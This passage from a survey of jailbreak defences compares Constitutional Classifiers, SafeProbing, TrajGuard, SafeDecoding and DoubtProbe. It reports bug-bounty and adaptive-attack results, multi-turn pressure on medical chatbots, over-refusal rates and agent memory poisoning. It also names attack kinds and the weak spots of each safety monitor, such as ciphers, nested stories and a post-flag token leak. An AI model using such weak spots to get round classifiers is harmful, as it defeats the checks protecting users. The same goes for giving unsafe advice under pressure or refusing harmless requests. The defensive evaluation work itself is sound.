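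The gains were smaller on several other models. Average attack success fell from 20.0% to 15.4% on Qwen 3 32B and from 33.3% to 31.6% on Qwen 3 8B. On Qwen 3 14B, it fell from 27.3% to 20.9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Out of 650 attack prompts given to the 14B model, the method blocked about 103 that had succeeded without it but let through about 56 that the undefended model had blocked.

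The choice of layer also matters. When the researchers applied the method to Llama's last layer instead of its twelfth, the model refused more than 96% of XSTest's harmless questions. The main settings had the lowest XSTest refusal rate in each comparison of alternatives, so the researchers may have chosen them using the same questions used to report the results. Most nearby settings worked almost as well, so this is less of a concern for Llama than for models whose best layer is unknown.

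A more basic problem is that C detected attacks poorly. In a separate experiment that left the replies unchanged, a high C caught almost no attack prompts at a threshold meant to limit false alarms on harmless prompts to 5%. Another version caught 77% within 32 tokens, but it first used labelled examples to learn which direction of the signal indicated an attack. Attention entropy itself separated openly harmful requests from mathematics problems very well at many layers, but it often did little better than chance at separating them from ordinary harmless instructions.

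The researchers say that C controls the strength of the intervention and is not a label of harmfulness. The results are consistent with this, but it doesn't explain why reversing an update blocks attacks while reducing refusals of harmless requests. When they analysed Llama's activations, they found that the intervention moved harmful prompts towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. This describes the selectivity but not its cause, so it gives little basis for predicting which new prompts will escape. The researchers leave adaptive attacks and attacks over several turns to future work, and Lu's team likewise used a fixed collection of attacks that predates capping.

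## Stopping a reply while it is being written: Constitutional Classifiers

Capping and the other methods described so far change what the chatbot writes. A program can instead let the chatbot write as usual, check the text as it grows, and stop the reply if it turns harmful. In the emergency example, steering lowers the chance that the reply opens with "Stay". With halting, that chance remains 70%, but the program cuts the reply off once it reads something like "Stay at home and rest".

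Halting leaves harmless replies unchanged unless the check raises a false alarm. It also works when none of the likely next words is safe, a situation in which value filtering fails. But a halted reply leaves the user with only broken-off text or a stock refusal, so a person with chest pain would not be told to call an ambulance.

### Written rules and two classifiers

Anthropic built its system for stopping replies mainly to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nearly all of them worked at Anthropic, so the reported results are the company's own. The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, for what content is permitted or forbidden. Anthropic's public announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example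 of permitting recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

The researchers turn these rules into training data. A model without safety training writes questions on each permitted and forbidden topic, then answers them. Other programs discard any refusals, translate and paraphrase the text, and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks. When Anthropic changes a rule, it can generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

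The classifiers are two language models trained on this data. The input classifier is an ordinary input filter. The output classifier reads only the reply and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The program stops the reply once this estimate passes a threshold.

As with Einbinder's value function, every token in a training example carries the label of the finished reply. A halt is final, however, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the current one. The training moves gradually from one to the other:

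> prediction = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The researchers raise ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, phasing in the maximum because training on it can be unstable. Suppose the estimates for the first four tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. At the fourth token, the prediction is 0.2 (the current estimate) when ω is 0 and 0.8 (the highest estimate so far) when ω is 1. If the reply is harmless, late training penalises the 0.8 even though the estimate has since fallen, because in real use the program might already have stopped the reply at the third token.

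### What paid attackers achieved

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. For each question, a language model used a checklist of expected details to compare the answer they obtained with those of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it earned at least half the unsafeguarded model's score.

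The researchers counted 183 participants as active and estimated that they spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it could be too high. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unsafeguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

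This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a product unusable. The result therefore shows that classifiers can be very hard to defeat when they are allowed to refuse that much ordinary traffic.

One apparent universal jailbreak came from a flaw in the software around the output classifier. The software could send participants up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged a reply.

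Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. Based on their best participant, they assume that an attacker gets full detail for 60% of steps and partial detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

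> 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The safeguards lower the chance of success on a single step from 95% to 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls by a factor of about (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰, or 36,000, on average, and the paper reports a median reduction of about 100,000 times. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and a novice could ask follow-up questions after a failure. But they show why a partly successful defence may greatly reduce the risk from a long project and do much less against a harm that takes one reply.

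### A usable version and a public challenge

The researchers then trained smaller classifiers on rules about chemical weapons and added many more examples of permitted content. They tested this version automatically with 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, some of a kind absent from the training data. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with only its safety training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The 4.4% figure may be somewhat too low, because the researchers had set the thresholds to catch as many attacks in their collection as their limits on false alarms allowed.

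The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, where false alarms are more likely. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Its graph also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count may exclude people who didn't pass any.

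Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers in response to attacks during the week. Still, the challenge took roughly as much effort as the earlier programme, and it produced a universal jailbreak when the earlier programme had not. The two used different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak evidently don't mean that none exists.

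### Reading the question and the reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which Anthropic announced in January 2026. Further tests had shown that attackers could split up or disguise harmful content so that neither the question nor the reply looked dangerous alone. The researchers therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

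The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the first system. To save money, the researchers added a cheaper classifier that screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. This first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's own activations while it writes:

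> estimated probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all layers, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. For one open model, the researchers calculate that such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

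Training the probe on whole-reply labels can cause false alarms. Suppose two replies share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate for the opening towards 50%. That is correct for a value function, which predicts how the reply will end. But a program that halts replies has to detect whether harm has appeared yet, and 50% is too high for a harmless opening.

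Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each token's training error by exp(z), where z is the probe's score before σ is applied, averaged over 16 tokens. If three positions in a reply score −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe therefore learns mainly from the passage that looks harmful, and it can treat the opening as harmless without penalty. In a harmless reply, the same weighting gives any confident false alarm a large penalty.

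When the probe's score is high enough, a separate exchange classifier reads the conversation, and the final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's and classifier's errors were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, so combining them caught more attacks. The probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests.

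### How much the successor improved

Paid attackers tested each design with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk failure when one attack got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. All the figures below come from Anthropic.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk failures | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Production traffic refused |
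|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system needs roughly 1% extra computing, down from 23.7% for the first system.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. The final version had the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on one failure in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards, some of the questions, and the version of Claude behind the classifiers also changed between tests.

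Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got the final version to answer all eight questions at half the detail. The same was true of the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paid programme's results therefore give only limited reassurance about the final version.

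Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the increase measured in the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system ran as a trial alongside the live service. In the paper's comparison, the first system refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final version flags about one query in 2,000, and some of those may be real attacks.

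Anthropic says in its announcement that internal probes are harder to fool because a model's activations are harder to manipulate than its output. The paper's tests show that a probe adds useful information, but they don't separately measure how well it resists deliberate attempts to mislead it. Anthropic also concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

### Asking the model about its own reply

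Two research methods from 2026 use a model's own signals to halt a reply, and both work on open models. SafeProbing, the method in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, is based on the observation that jailbroken models sometimes end a harmful answer with a warning about it. The researchers concluded that the model still had information about the danger but kept writing because the text so far made continuing most likely.

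At randomly chosen points, the program adds "Note that this is" to the unfinished reply and measures how likely a model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The user never sees these words. The score is the average of −log P over the tokens of that phrase, where P is each token's probability. A low score means the warning fits the reply. If the score is below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability above about 14% per token, the program stops the reply and shows a fixed refusal.

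The original model writes the reply, and a lightly retrained copy checks it. The researchers trained the copy on about 1,000 examples to make the warning more likely after harmful text and less likely after harmless text. Even without this training, the checks on Qwen 2.5 7B blocked 90% of attacks of three difficult kinds, compared with 93% with it.

The choice of phrase affects how many replies the program catches. On replies to one kind of attack, the untrained Qwen's median score was 0.35 for "illegal and unethical" and 2.15 for "against the law". At the same threshold, the program would have missed more than half of these replies if it had used "against the law".

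### Following the activations over many tokens

*TrajGuard* looks for a gradual drift in the activations. A disguised request may resemble a harmless one at first, but as the model spells out harmful steps, its activations increasingly resemble those produced by openly malicious requests. To measure this, the researchers recorded activations for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions at eight layers. For each new token, the program calculates

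> risk = distance from the harmless group − distance from the malicious group

It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely each group is spread. For a single number, this is the gap from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation. If the harmless group has a standard deviation of 2 and the malicious group has one of 4, a token 6 units from the harmless average and 4 units from the malicious average has distances of 3 and 1. Its risk is 2.

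Because one unusual token could be noise, the program averages the risk over eight tokens and all eight layers, then updates a running score made up of 80% of the old score and 20% of the new average. It raises an alert only after the score has stayed above a threshold for three tokens in a row. For example, if the threshold is 1 and the averaged risk jumps from 0 to 2 and stays there, the running score passes 1 at the fourth token and the alert comes at the sixth.

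An alert only pauses the reply. The program gives the question and the partial reply to a language model, by default the one writing the reply, and asks for a one-word verdict. The reply ends if the verdict is "unsafe", but if it is "safe", the program resets the score and the reply continues. Without this second check, false alarms on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points.

| | SafeProbing | TrajGuard |
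|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 7 kinds, each built on 520 harmful requests | 12 kinds, built on 100 harmful requests |
| Average attack success | Qwen 2.5: 69% → 5%; Mistral: 88% → 2% | Llama 2: 52% → 2%; Llama 3.1: 57% → 4%; Mistral: 75% → 10%; Vicuna: 75% → 5% |
| False alarms on XSTest's harmless prompts | 18 prompts on Qwen, 11 on Mistral | 1.5 percentage points more than without the defence, on Vicuna |
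| Delay | 48% slower when checking a fifth of tokens, 12% when checking a twentieth | 5.2 milliseconds per token |

The table can't show which method is better, because the requests, most of the attacks and the judges differ. If the researchers used all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts, SafeProbing wrongly stopped about 7% on Qwen and 4% on Mistral. Vicuna wrongly refused 37% of harmless prompts without any defence, and TrajGuard added 1.5 points to that, so a user would still meet many refusals.

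Both defenses did worse against some attacks than their averages suggest. With SafeProbing, one attack that used disguised wording succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 31% on Qwen 3 8B and 39% on GLM-4 9B. TrajGuard's weakest results were on Mistral, where ciphers and nested stories each succeeded 19% of the time. In TrajGuard's tests, an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the reply the top harm score of 5, so some partly harmful replies may have counted as blocked.

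Qwen3Guard, a filter that read only the prompt, blocked attacks almost as well as TrajGuard in the same tests, with average attack success rates of 7% to 9%. But it increased the false alarm rate on XSTest by 12.4 percentage points and took about eight times as long. TrajGuard's main advantage over Qwen3Guard is therefore its accuracy on harmless prompts.

TrajGuard's second check could also be a weakness, because the attack has already influenced the model that gives the verdict. When the researchers replaced that model with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on similar attacks, the success rate on Mistral fell from 19% to 10% for ciphers and from 19% to 6% for nested stories. Both studies used fixed collections of attacks. The TrajGuard researchers acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence might shape the activations to avoid an alert.

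### Too early to judge, or too late to help

After one word, a classifier has too little text to judge. After a full sentence, it can judge better, but the user may have read the sentence. TrajGuard's results on Vicuna show what waiting costs and gains:

| Tokens in a row above the threshold | Attack success | Increase in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8.9 points |
| 3 | 5% | 1.5 points |
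| 5 | 10% | 0.8 points |

For most kinds of attack, TrajGuard stopped the reply after an average of 18 to 33 tokens. For nested stories, it took about 86, presumably because the harmless scene-setting is longer. The researchers typically limited replies to 128 tokens, so the tests provide little evidence about harm that appears later.

Checking only finished replies delays detection and can also make it less reliable. One kind of attack on Qwen hid the request inside an ordinary task, such as completing a table. SafeProbing blocked 33% of these attempts when it checked only finished replies, compared with 88% when it checked replies as they were being written. One sample reply explained identity theft and closed with a paragraph about protecting people. The score was as low as 0.07 in the harmful part but rose to 5.29 at the end, so a final check would have let the whole reply through.

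Sharma and colleagues examined how much harmful text gets through before the output classifier stops a reply. In their automated test, the system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 attacks when scored on complete replies. The researchers then cut each reply at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the text up to that point was already harmful, which raises the failure rate by 1.17 percentage points.

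That low figure depends on the subject, because instructions for making a weapon are long and much less useful without their second half. "Stay at home and rest, you will feel better in the morning" is only about 14 tokens long, so TrajGuard would usually stop the reply after that sentence was complete. If SafeProbing checks a random 5% of tokens, it has a 49% chance of checking none of those 14. Checking 20% reduces that chance to 4%.

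An operator could hold back the latest 30 tokens until the check has processed them. Users would wait slightly longer for the first words, but the reply would stop before they saw the dangerous sentence. This helps only if the check recognises the sentence as dangerous.

### Why weapons classifiers say little about everyday advice

Anthropic trained its chemical-weapons classifiers to ignore most other harms. The published rules for "harmless" content include a list headed "harmful non-chemistry", with entries such as planning a school shooting. "Harmless" here means only that the content poses no chemical-weapons risk, and other safeguards have to deal with it. The classifiers' record therefore gives no reason to doubt CCDH's finding that Claude sometimes helped with openly violent requests, and it provides no evidence that the classifiers would stop bad medical advice.

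Anthropic could write rules for emergency advice and generate training data from them, but this would be harder than doing so for nerve agents. Almost nobody needs a recipe for a nerve agent, so a classifier can block it whoever asks, whereas advice to stay at home is right for many patients and dangerous for a few. An exchange classifier would have the symptoms in its input, unlike the original output classifier, but a false claim that a doctor had recommended rest could mislead it.

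The measure of success would also have to change. Sharma and colleagues accept that attackers may get some answers, as long as no method works across a whole field, but a single bad answer can harm someone having a heart attack. Disguising prompts also hinders someone seeking weapons information more than someone seeking bad medical advice, because it can make the model less capable. Two attacks on Claude Opus 4 lowered its score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. That drop would matter to someone who needs accurate chemistry, but even a much weaker model can tell a heart attack patient to rest.

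The research methods have a similar gap. SafeProbing's phrase would be a poor fit for advice to rest, even when that advice is dangerous, because it is neither illegal nor obviously unethical. TrajGuard's reference groups are general harmless and malicious instructions, and its developers say that specialised fields such as biomedicine may need new ones. A frightened patient's question isn't malicious, and the activations for a kindly worded wrong answer might never drift towards the malicious group.

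If a classifier did catch the bad advice, the program would still need something better to show than a refusal. It could replace the reply with a fixed instruction to call an ambulance, but that would be wrong if the classifier had mistakenly flagged advice about a cold. SafeProbing leaves gentler responses, such as guided rephrasing, to future work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using the classifier's signals to guide the model's choice of words, which would combine stopping a reply with steering it, but they have not reported testing this.

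## Attackers who retry and adapt

Anthropic's paid testers could read a refusal, change their prompt and try again. Researchers have tested most other defences only on static attack sets, which are fixed lists of prompts written without knowledge of the defence. A low attack success rate on such a list shows that the defence stops most of those prompts, but a real attacker can write new ones.

A defence tested on a short list of attacks can also look stronger than it is by chance. If it blocks all 50 attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker who made 50 more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

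Old attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. In the original SafeDecoding tests, suffixes found by gradient search always worked on the undefended Vicuna. When Mia and colleagues tried this kind of attack on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, it failed on all 50 requests even without a defence. With almost any defence added to that model, the attack's success rate would be close to 0%, which lowers the defence's average without showing that it has any effect.

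*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. Attackers who adapted to the defences got past all 12, and for most of them the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The defences relied on prompts, training, filters or information hidden from the attacker, and none was a decoding-time method. The result is therefore a reason to distrust tests of decoding-time guidance that use fixed attacks, but it doesn't measure how well guidance would resist adaptive ones.

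### How retries add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

> chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent tries has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). At 25% per try, roughly the rate at which a claimed doctor's advice swayed MedGemma on emergency questions, five tries give about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵).

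Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the success probability as unknown instead of using one average for every request. If half the requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 2%, but only about 44% of requests succeed within 50 tries. This kind of variation always makes the share of requests that succeed lower than the formula gives for the average rate.

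Greedy decoding lowers the figure further for an attacker who doesn't change the prompt, because the same input should produce the same reply each time. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises it. Continuing the same conversation can raise or lower it, since the model's earlier replies become part of its input.

An attacker can eventually succeed by repeating the same request if the chatbot samples its words. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repetition appeared to work for 100% of requests when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the responses, and 42% in an informal manual review. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. It remains unclear how many of the extra successes were real, because more sampling also produces more incoherent text that a judge may count as a success.

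The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of refusals as harmful answers, 50 refusals have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. A judge accurate enough for single attempts may therefore be too unreliable for a test with many retries.

Some attackers need more than one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also measures how often an attack works on all k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is pᵏ, or about 0.1% for five attempts at 25%. Someone who plants an injection on a web page acts only once but aims to affect many users. If 1,000 patients' chatbots read the page and the attack works 2% of the time, about 20 patients get the dangerous advice.

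### Sixteen defences under the same attacks

Developers usually test their own defences and choose the models, attacks and judges themselves. Mia and colleagues offer a more independent comparison in their September 2026 survey. They sort defences by the part of the system they protect. They further divide those that protect the model itself by whether they act during training, on the input, during generation or on the finished reply. They ran 16 defences against the same nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5-mini judged the replies, with manual checks.

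The 16 included SafeDecoding, which steers the first two tokens, and SafeProbing, which checks the reply during generation and stops it if it looks harmful. The table shows their results for six of the attacks and their averages across all nine.

| Kind of attack | No defence | SafeDecoding | SafeProbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable prompt evolved by genetic search | 76% | 28% | 12% |
| Request disguised as a coding task | 62% | 40% | 4% |
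| Nested stories | 42% | 44% | 2% |
| Prompt rewritten in a branching search | 40% | 24% | 18% |
| Cipher | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt rewritten by another model | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| Average of all nine | 34.0% | 17.6% | 5.1% |

SafeDecoding halved the average attack success rate but did not lower the rate for nested stories. In its developers' tests, that attack never succeeded on Vicuna or Llama 2 with the defence on. The two sets of tests used different models and judges, but the new result is consistent with the known weakness of guiding only two tokens.

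SafeProbing did at least as well as SafeDecoding against every attack. Its advantage is good evidence that monitoring the whole reply helps, although the results come from one model and only 50 requests per attack.

Some defences that don't act during generation had similar or lower attack success rates. Paraphrasing the user's prompt cut the average to 0.7%, and adding a safety reminder cut it to 6.4%. But Llama refused 33% of XSTest's harmless prompts with paraphrasing and 22% with the reminder, compared with 8.0% without a defence and 6.4% with either SafeDecoding or SafeProbing. JBShield, which changes the model's activations, cut attack success to 3.6%, but the model then refused 88% of the harmless prompts.

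SafeDecoding's over-refusal rate seems to depend heavily on the setup. On Qwen 3.5 4B, SafeDecoding raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2.4% to 15.6%. The 15.6% rate and the 6.4% on Llama are both far below the 81% implied by Chiniya and colleagues' comparison.

On Qwen, SafeDecoding also lowered a combined score for the relevance, quality and helpfulness of answers from 76% to 57%. The average number of tokens the model used for reasoning fell from 1,020 to 11. The paper doesn't explain this drop, but steering the first tokens may have made the model start answering immediately. If so, a method developed before reasoning models were common could make them less capable even on harmless questions.

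Mia and colleagues also rank the defences by an overall score, but the ranking is a poor guide for an operator who expects attacks. The undefended Llama comes second out of 17. The score gives equal weight to security, usefulness and efficiency, and its security part uses XSTest's plain questions, which Llama already handled well. The top-ranked defence, Self-Eval, let through an average of 18% across the nine attacks, more than three times SafeProbing's rate.

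The survey recommends measuring how much a defence adds to a model's existing safety, and testing several models and kinds of attack. It calls adaptive and persistent attackers "underexplored". Its own comparison doesn't fill this gap. It gives only one rate for each pairing of attack and defence, so it doesn't show how the rate changes with more tries, and it doesn't describe redesigning the attacks for each defence.

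An attack on an agent, a system that plans, stores information and uses tools, can also succeed even when the final reply is safe. In a separate test, Self-Eval reduced harmful final replies to 0% under an attack on the agent's memory, but 96% of the stored memories were unsafe and the agent retrieved the planted material every time. A planted memory can affect later conversations without another attempt by the attacker. Guidance that evaluates only the text of the current reply would not remove it.

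### Four turns against a medical chatbot

In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested what happens when a user keeps pressing a chatbot for medical advice. They started with 466 questions from PatientSafetyBench, a public test set covering harmful advice, misdiagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and discrimination. They followed each question with three attack messages to make a four-turn conversation.

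They wrote those messages in three ways. The first used fixed messages that moved from urgency to false authority to emotional pressure. The second kept that order but had a language model reword each message after reading the chatbot's last reply. In the third, the live attack, GPT-4o-mini read the whole conversation and chose its own tactics. GPT-4o-mini also scored each reply from 1 to 5, and they counted replies scoring 3 or more as unsafe.

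| Chatbot and attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed messages | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reworded messages | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, live attack | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, live attack | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

A static test would have understated the risk for GPT-4.1-mini by about 20 percentage points at the fourth turn. Rewording alone hardly helped the attacker, so Sheoran and Hao attribute the gap to the attacker's freedom to choose tactics. That can't be the full explanation, because about half of the live attacker's first follow-ups simply restated the request.

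The two chatbots looked almost equally safe on the first question, but one then became safer and the other less safe. Claude named the manipulation in 1% of its first replies and 39% of its fourth. An attempt can therefore make the next one more or less likely to succeed, depending on the model.

Claude's 4.1% understates how often an attacker gets at least one unsafe reply, because earlier replies count too and 31.8% of conversations had an unsafe one at the first turn. Adding the four rates gives an upper limit of about 75%, so the true share is between 31.8% and about 75%. However, many of the unsafe replies were answers to the plain opening question, which was not an attack.

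For harmful medical advice, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate rose from 6% to 62%. The judge behind these figures saw only the latest message and reply, so it could miss danger that depended on symptoms mentioned earlier. The same model was used as both judge and attacker. Neither chatbot had a system prompt, which an operator would normally add.

The defence in the study was a classifier that read each user message and the conversation before it. If it detected one of the five risks, the program added a warning to the message before passing it to the chatbot. This defence changes the input rather than guiding the reply as it is generated. It cut the unsafe rate under the live attack from 78.8% to 26.6% at the fourth turn, but 46.1% of replies were still unsafe at the second turn.

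By the fourth turn, the classifier picked the right category only 48.5% of the time. It still helped because it usually detected that something was wrong, and even a warning about the wrong risk could make the chatbot more careful. However, it raised false alarms on 45% of 100 harmless XSTest prompts. A version using Claude did so on 16%, but Sheoran and Hao did not use it in the main defence test.

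Their conclusion that nearly half of safe patient questions would trigger the classifier is probably too pessimistic, since XSTest's prompts are deliberately alarming and mostly not medical. A false alarm adds a warning instead of blocking the message, so it may not lead to a refusal. The reported results don't show how often it would.

### DoubtProbe and a method that rewinds

In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare their defence of the same name with nine others. DoubtProbe checks the user's prompt in two ways. In one check, a language model breaks the request into parts, rebuilds it from those parts alone and looks for missing content, which may indicate a disguise. The other check directly assesses whether the prompt is unsafe. DoubtProbe blocks the request if the prompt fails either check.

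The paper discusses SafeDecoding but doesn't test it. The closest method in the comparison is RAIN, in which the model evaluates its own text during generation and rewinds when necessary. These are the results on Qwen 2.5 72B:

| | No defence | RAIN | DoubtProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, nine sets of harmful prompts | 23.7% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| Prompts found by random search | 83.0% | 0% | 0% |
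| Role-play prompts | 42.8% | 39.7% | 24.9% |
| Harmless requests refused, average of two sets | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.9% |

RAIN cut the average by about two-thirds with few extra refusals, but it barely affected role play. DoubtProbe did better overall, but its developers designed the comparison. All these prompts came from existing collections or stored results of earlier attacks.

Yin and colleagues then let three automated attackers revise their prompts against DoubtProbe. The attackers succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests. The method that reached 10% had succeeded only 4.9% of the time with stored prompts. The two tests used different requests and success criteria, so the increase only roughly indicates how much adaptation helps. Yin and colleagues didn't test any other defence against these attackers, so the success rate of adaptive attacks against RAIN is unknown.

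### What the defenders can reply

A defence can be useful without stopping everyone. If each attempt on Llama had an independent 34% chance of success, an attacker would have an 87% chance of getting through within five tries. At SafeProbing's 5.1% rate, that chance would be 23%. Many people will give up by then. Someone who isn't attacking at all, such as an honest patient who misquotes a doctor, may send only one message, so the single-attempt rate is what matters for them.

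The benefit shrinks as the attacker keeps trying. An attack that works 5.1% of the time has a 93% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours to get a plan from each of four protected products. The extra effort also matters less when the attacker needs only one answer, as with bad medical advice.

Services can limit the number of attempts. With p = 2%, a limit of five reduces the chance of success from 64% over 50 tries to about 10%. But an attacker with ten accounts still gets 50 tries unless the service connects the accounts. Services also have to suspend attackers quickly, and the suspension in GAO's tests came too late to matter.

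There is no known public measurement of how much such limits reduce attack success. Such limits could also hurt patients, who may rephrase a question several times because they are frightened or didn't understand the answer. The limits can't stop anyone from practising on a downloaded model such as MedGemma, and they do little against an injection that reaches the chatbot through other people's accounts.

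Layering defenses helps only to the extent that the layers miss different attacks. If two independent checks each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1%, but if both miss the same attacks, they still miss 10% together. A false claim about a doctor, for example, might mislead the chatbot, its value function and a classifier that reads the conversation at once.

DoubtProbe provides some evidence that layers can cover each other's weaknesses. Of the attacks disguised as code or ciphers, 0.4% succeeded against the rebuilding check alone and 8.7% against the direct check alone. For prompts that another model had rewritten, the rates were 34.2% and 4.9%. With both checks in place, 0.1% of the disguised attacks and 4.9% of the rewritten prompts succeeded.

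The role-play result is harder to accept. The rebuilding check alone lowered attack success by only about half a percentage point, from 42.8% to 42.3%. The direct check alone allowed 32.6%, so adding the rebuilding check should leave at least 32.1%, but the paper reports 24.9% for the two together. Variation between runs could explain part of the gap, but the figure shouldn't count as evidence for layering until someone repeats the test.

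Anthropic's final system also combines two signals whose errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Nasr and colleagues, however, found that stacking filters did not solve the problem, though they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. The evidence supports adding a layer that makes different mistakes, but operators have to test the combined system under attack rather than estimate its failure rate by multiplying those of the separate layers.

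### What a fair test needs

The attacker should know how the defence works and have time to use that knowledge. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system, and advise developers to spend time trying to break their own methods first. Runs with and without guidance should face equally determined attackers.

The test report should state the number of attempts and the success rate after, say, 1, 5 and 50 attempts. It should list results from fresh conversations separately from those of further turns in the same conversation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that researchers publish a record of individual attempts, which would let readers see whether a few easy requests account for most of the successes.

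People also have to check the judge, particularly because an adaptive attacker may fool the judge instead of the chatbot. For emergency advice, clinicians should read the full conversations for a sample of both successes and refusals. The judge should be a different model from the attacker and from any model used in the defence.

Evaluators should measure over-refusal in the same run, with the guidance at the same strength. If developers can tighten the guidance for attacks and loosen it for harmless questions, the two rates won't show how a single usable system handles both. Some of the harmless conversations should last several turns, because honest patients also push back and mention what their doctors told them.
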